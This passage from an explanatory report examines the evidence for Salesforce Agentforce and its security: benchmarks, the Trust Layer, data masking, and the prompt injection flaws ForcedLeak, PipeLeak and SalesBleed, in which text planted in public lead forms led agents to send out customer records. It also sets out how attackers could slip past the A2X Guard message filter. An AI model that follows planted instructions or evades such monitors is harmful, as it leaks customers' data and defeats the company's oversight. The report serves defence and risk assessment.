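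Agents still fail harder tests about half the time. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, in which agents plan and carry out tasks in simulated business systems. The best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 51.1% of the tasks. In October 2026, Salesforce researchers released a stricter test of their own, with 555 tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) counts a task as a success only if it passes every check set for it, which can include leaving protected records unchanged. For the shop, such a test could catch an agent that pays the right refund but also alters another customer's order.

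### What the customer figures count

Salesforce supports its claims for Agentforce mainly with results from customers and from its own help site. In December 2024, about two months after launch, Salesforce reported that Agentforce was solving 83% of queries on the site without a human. The company did not explain what it counted as solved. If it counted every conversation that never reached a person, the figure includes customers who gave up. Salesforce also reported that the number of issues needing a person had halved. This is better evidence that staff had less work, but customers who stopped asking would also lower that number.

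In a December 2024 announcement, the chief technology officer of the accounting firm 1-800Accountant said Agentforce was managing "up to 90%" of incoming requests. In June 2025, Salesforce announced that Agentforce had resolved 70% of the firm's administrative chats during the busiest weeks of the tax season. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that performance got worse. The first is a maximum and may include requests that the agent passed to the right person, while the second counts only administrative chats that the agent resolved.

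The customer totals are also vague. In June 2025, Salesforce counted 8,000 customers that had "signed up to deploy" Agentforce. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) gives a year-end figure of 18,500 organisations, but describes them as having "begun their transformations" with Salesforce. Either total could include companies without an agent that serves any customers.

In a 2025 podcast interview, Benioff said that Salesforce had cut its support staff from about 9,000 people to 5,000 because AI agents had taken over part of the work. Salesforce probably wouldn't have made such a large cut if the agents did nothing useful, but the cut was a management decision and doesn't measure the quality of the agents' answers. Salesforce also moved some of these people to other jobs.

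By late 2026, Salesforce's main figure was a count of tasks. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October, compared with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period. The total includes work done by AI features as well as agents. It also depends on what Salesforce counts as one task. If looking up an order, checking the date and paying a refund count separately, one late parcel produces three tasks. The restatement makes earlier totals hard to compare with this one. Use is probably growing fast, but the count doesn't show how many tasks went well.

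### Revenue and customers' doubts

Revenue is a better sign of whether customers find Agentforce worth paying for, but Salesforce left it out of its results of 2 December 2026 after reporting it separately for four quarters, according to Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. Faisal puts the last figure at more than $1.5 billion of annual recurring revenue, the subscription income a company expects over a year. That is about 3% of Salesforce's annualised revenue, based on the $11.63 billion that Wheatley (2026) reports for the latest quarter in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

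The figure was still rising quickly when it was last published, so its absence since then doesn't show that sales have fallen. Faisal notes that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in the licences customers already buy, which makes revenue from agents harder to separate from other revenue. This bundling also makes revenue weaker evidence of use, because customers can pay for agents without using them.

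Growth in the revenue that Salesforce reports as "Agentforce Apps" may have little to do with Agentforce. Salesforce (2026) now divides its revenue mainly into that category and "Data 360, Platform & Other". Agentforce Apps includes the sales and service applications that the company sold for many years before it had agents. Dina (2026) reported in *Salesforce drops 'Agentforce' from product names* that the company removed "Agentforce" from the names of top products in September 2026 and brought back the older name Sales Cloud.

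Independent evidence from customers is scarce and less favourable than the evidence Salesforce provides. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* covered a report in which customers doubted that their data and their use of agents were mature enough. These doubts are partly about the customers' own records rather than Agentforce, but inaccurate records can still make an agent give wrong answers. If a shop's delivery dates are wrong, for example, its agent may refuse valid refund requests even when the model and the script work correctly.

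## Limits on data and tools, and the security flaws found

Testing and monitoring help a company find an agent's mistakes. The harm from a mistake or an attack depends on what the agent can read and do. Some of Agentforce's limits apply regardless of the language model's output, while others work only if the model follows them.

### Permissions, instructions and handover to people

Salesforce permissions determine which records and fields each user can see or change, and Agentforce applies them to agents too. According to Salesforce's guide to context engineering, Agentforce treats a model's tool call as a suggestion and, before running it, checks whether the user may update the record or give a discount of the proposed size. An employee who can't open another region's accounts therefore shouldn't be able to reach them through an agent.

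A persuasive message doesn't affect this check, but the company decides how strict the limit is. Most of the online shop's customers have no Salesforce account, so its service agent works under its own account, which needs access to everyone's orders. Permissions alone won't stop the agent from telling one customer about another's parcel, so the shop also needs a fixed identity check.

A company can also instruct an agent to discuss only certain topics, which keeps ordinary conversations on topic but is weak protection against someone who wants to get around it. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud business regard such instructions as suggestions. They recommend denying an agent access to everything it hasn't been expressly allowed to use. Martin (2025) reports in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead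 Vulnerability Exposed* that when the security company Noma tested Agentforce in 2025, the agent answered general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce data. The confidentiality rules in CRMArena-Pro had the same weakness.

Handover to a human helps when the agent detects a problem or the customer notices one. If the agent looks up the wrong order and doesn't detect the mistake, nothing prompts it to hand over. Requiring a person's approval before an action gives more protection, because the person can stop a refund or an email before it goes out. Approval also takes staff time, and someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

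### What the Einstein Trust Layer does for agents

The Einstein Trust Layer is Salesforce's set of safeguards between company data and language models. It includes agreements that outside model providers won't keep the data they receive or train on it. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* calls these agreements the first line of defence. They reduce the risk that a customer's address will later appear in a provider's files or models. The provider still has to process the address, and the agreements don't affect what the agent does with it.

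Data masking is meant to keep such details from the provider altogether. The software looks for patterns, such as the number of digits in a social security number, and for database fields that a company has marked as sensitive. It replaces what it finds before the text goes to the model, then restores the original details in the reply. In an example from Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, the name "Jim" becomes a numbered placeholder for a person.

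Salesforce has turned masking off for Agentforce, though it remains available for other AI features, such as suggested replies for service staff. The company says it did so because masking slows agents down and interferes with their planning, and because many customers found their agents' answers less accurate with it on. For instance, an agent can't find accounts similar to a given one if that account's details are masked. Salesforce's training material also describes a ten-digit order number that the software mistakes for an American phone number and masks, which would make it hard for an agent to trace a late parcel.

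The decision is defensible, but a buyer could easily miss it. Salesforce's *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* (2025) lists the removal of personal information among the safeguards that the Trust Layer brings to agents. A 2026 press article about securing agents, by Härtfelder in *Salesforce*, likewise describes the Trust Layer as removing personal data before outside models receive it, though Härtfelder may have been describing the Trust Layer in general. A company that has to keep card numbers away from outside models shouldn't rely on masking in Agentforce. It can block the agent's access to those fields instead.

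The Trust Layer also scans the text going into and out of a model and scores how likely it is to be harmful. According to Salesforce's 2025 description, the system flags such text by category and stores it for review, which does not in itself block it. The score also does little to catch a polite request for another customer's address, because the request contains nothing offensive. Finally, an audit trail tracks each prompt through the process, which helps staff investigate a leak only after it has happened.

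### Outside tools and hosted models

With Agentforce 3, Salesforce aimed to connect agents to many more tools. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a supplier runs a server that lists its tools and what they do, and an agent can call them without custom code for each connection. Salesforce planned to build MCP support into Agentforce in July 2025. It also expanded AgentExchange, its catalogue of add-ons for agents, to include MCP servers from more than 30 partners, which agents would reach through a secure gateway. MuleSoft could turn a company's existing interfaces into MCP servers with security policies, activity logs and traffic limits.

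The PayPal server shows the trade-off between what an agent can do and the harm its mistakes can cause. Salesforce said the server would let an agent track shipping, issue refunds, place orders, process payments and manage subscriptions. If an agent can only track shipping, picking the wrong parcel misinforms a customer. If it also issued 2,000 refunds a month, averaging $60, and 1% were wrong, the shop would lose about $1,200 a month.

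An attack could cost much more, because an attacker can repeat whatever works. The shop can limit the loss with a fixed rule that allows one refund per order, paid only to the original buyer. It should also leave out the payment and subscription tools, which the agent doesn't need for late parcels. The catalogue and gateway help a company choose suppliers and control traffic, but they don't establish whether a particular refund is justified.

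Agentforce 3 also let customers use Anthropic's Claude models inside what Salesforce calls its trust boundary. The models run on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the traffic stays encrypted within Salesforce's private network. Salesforce had this in a pilot or beta test in June 2025 and planned general availability for July. This setup addresses much of the concern a bank or hospital would have about sending unmasked data to an outside provider. However, the model still receives the real names and numbers, so the setup doesn't prevent the agent from sending them to the wrong person.

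### Why permissions don't stop prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions contained in text that it should treat only as data. An attacker can type the text into a chat or, in an indirect attack, leave it in an email, document or database record for an agent to read later. The model receives both the company's instructions and the attacker's text as language, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* lists data breaches and loss of customer trust among the possible consequences.

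An employee might ask an agent to summarise new sales enquiries, one of which contains an instruction to collect other customers' details. If the employee and the agent are both allowed to read those details, every lookup passes the permission check, because the check covers whose access the agent is using, not who wanted the lookup. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called such a model a "confused deputy" acting for the attacker, according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat. Narrow permissions still reduce what the agent can collect.

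In June 2025, after a similar flaw called EchoLeak was found in Microsoft's Copilot, Gruss of the security company Aim told Fortune (2025) that platforms like Agentforce could have the same problem. No one had yet published a case in Agentforce. Noma reported one to Salesforce less than seven weeks later.

### ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed

Noma called its finding ForcedLeak. It affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that saves what visitors type into a public form as a sales lead. If an employee later asked an agent about a lead containing planted instructions, the agent could send customer records to an outsider. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the data at risk included contact details, information about possible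 sales and internal communications.

One cause was an expired registration for an address on Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses. Anyone could have bought the address and received data there. Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took the address back and, on 8 September, began preventing agents from sending output to addresses outside the trusted list. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

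The Hacker News (2025) describes the new restriction as "defense-in-depth", meaning an extra barrier in case an injection succeeds. The restriction doesn't stop the agent from following planted text, so an attacker could in principle make it change a record instead of sending one out. Salesforce had announced better detection of prompt injection in May 2025, but the detector either missed Noma's text or wasn't active in Noma's tests.

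In April 2026, another security company, Capsule, published a related weakness called PipeLeak. The planted text again came through a public lead form, but this time the agent emailed the data out. Capsule showed that a single form entry could cause an agent to send many lead records at once, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

A third flaw, SalesBleed, bypassed the restriction Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. Zenity Labs reported it in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). Zenity's demonstration collected only company names and deal sizes, but the record-lookup tool it used could typically reach accounts, contacts and more.

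| Finding | Published | Way in | Way out | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Public lead form | An expired address on the trusted list | Recovered the address and limited output to trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Public lead form | Email | Fixed the reported case and made human confirmation the default for emails |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | Public lead form | A gap in the limits on output | Closed the gap |

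The attacks all got in the same way, and Salesforce responded mainly by blocking the routes they used to send data out. This is a sensible priority because a block on output works even when the model has been fooled, but researchers can keep looking for another way to get data out. Capsule calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to sensitive data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. A company can prevent this kind of leak by removing any one of the three. The shop could, for example, have one agent that reads public enquiries but can't open other customers' records, and another that handles existing orders but never reads the enquiries.

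### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

There is no confirmed case of criminals stealing data through any of these three flaws. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes the Capsule vulnerabilities as exploited "in practice". The other accounts describe only demonstrations by researchers, so the entry probably misreports those as a real attack.

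The lack of a known theft is only modestly reassuring. Salesforce declined to answer questions from The Register (2025) about whether anyone had abused ForcedLeak. A victim might not notice a theft, since the agent would be using its normal access. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

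Thieves have taken Salesforce data without exploiting a flaw in Agentforce. In June 2026, the market intelligence company Klue found that an intruder had used its connections to customers' systems to reach their Salesforce records. The victims included several security companies, according to Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*. An outside service with access to a company's records can therefore expose them even if Salesforce's own software works correctly. Each supplier that a company connects to its agents adds a similar risk.

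### Who is responsible for safe settings

Salesforce accepted that PipeLeak involved prompt injection, but reportedly called the way the data got out "configuration-specific". Customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the deeper problem was insecure default settings.

Capsule's first point is overstated. The shop could require human approval only for emailing customer data to a new address, and the agent could still do most of its work, such as answering questions and looking up orders, on its own. The second point is stronger. Collecting enquiries through a public form and having an agent read them are both normal uses of Salesforce, so combining them wasn't reckless. Salesforce's reported decision to make confirmation the default for emails suggests that it came to consider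 the old default unsafe.

Some of the responsibility is easy to assign. Only Salesforce could recover an expired address on its own trusted list or repair its limits on output, and only the customer knows which records its agent needs and how large a mistaken refund it can afford. Responsibility for default settings is harder to assign, but Salesforce should carry most of it, because it chooses them and hears about attacks across all its customers, while a small shop may have nobody who would think to change them. A company that knowingly switches off a confirmation step to save time takes on much more of the risk.

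A patch from Salesforce doesn't remove planted instructions already in a customer's database, so Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious text.

### Salesforce's security measures in 2026

In August 2026, Salesforce described its defences as three layers: internal protections that customers don't see, controls they can configure, and products they can add. According to Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* (2026), the Trust Layer is one of the configurable controls, and customers can set rules for which prompts it allows or blocks. The add-on products include Event Monitoring and Security Center, which give a company a closer view of activity in its systems. Customers who don't add them may therefore find it harder to notice a misused agent.

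Doug Miller, who manages Salesforce's response to threats, recommends treating each agent as a separate identity and making its actions reversible. Separate identities make it easier to give each agent only the access it needs. Reversibility helps with errors such as a wrongly changed order, but not with leaks, because nobody can recall a customer list once an outsider has it.

Salesforce also has an internal agent that looks for vulnerabilities and recommends fixes. The company says it can cut a week's work to less than an hour. Salesforce took at least seven weeks to fix SalesBleed, finishing two days before it published that claim. Installing a known patch is much easier than redesigning a safeguard, so the two times aren't directly comparable, but the longer one is more relevant to flaws in Agentforce itself.

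Another measure screens messages from outside agents. Salesforce now offers MCP servers to these agents through AIforce, and customers' personal AI agents may also contact a company's agents directly. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes A2X Guard, a Salesforce system that checks each incoming message against the conversation so far and the company's written policies. It can pass a message, hold it for a person to review or block it. Checking the whole conversation matters because an agent might claim a manager's approval in one message and ask for a larger refund several messages later.

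The researchers tested A2X Guard on 391 conversations between agents, which contained 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations. It caught 75% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, given the same rules, caught 79% but flagged about a third of harmless messages, far too many for staff to review. If errors were independent, even a 2.3% rate would produce at least one false alarm in roughly a quarter of harmless conversations of average length (13 messages).

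A2X Guard still missed about 400 violations. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 75% chance of being caught, at least one of four attempts will get through about 68% of the time. Blocking an agent after its first violation would lower that figure, but the shop would still need its fixed refund limits for messages the filter misses.
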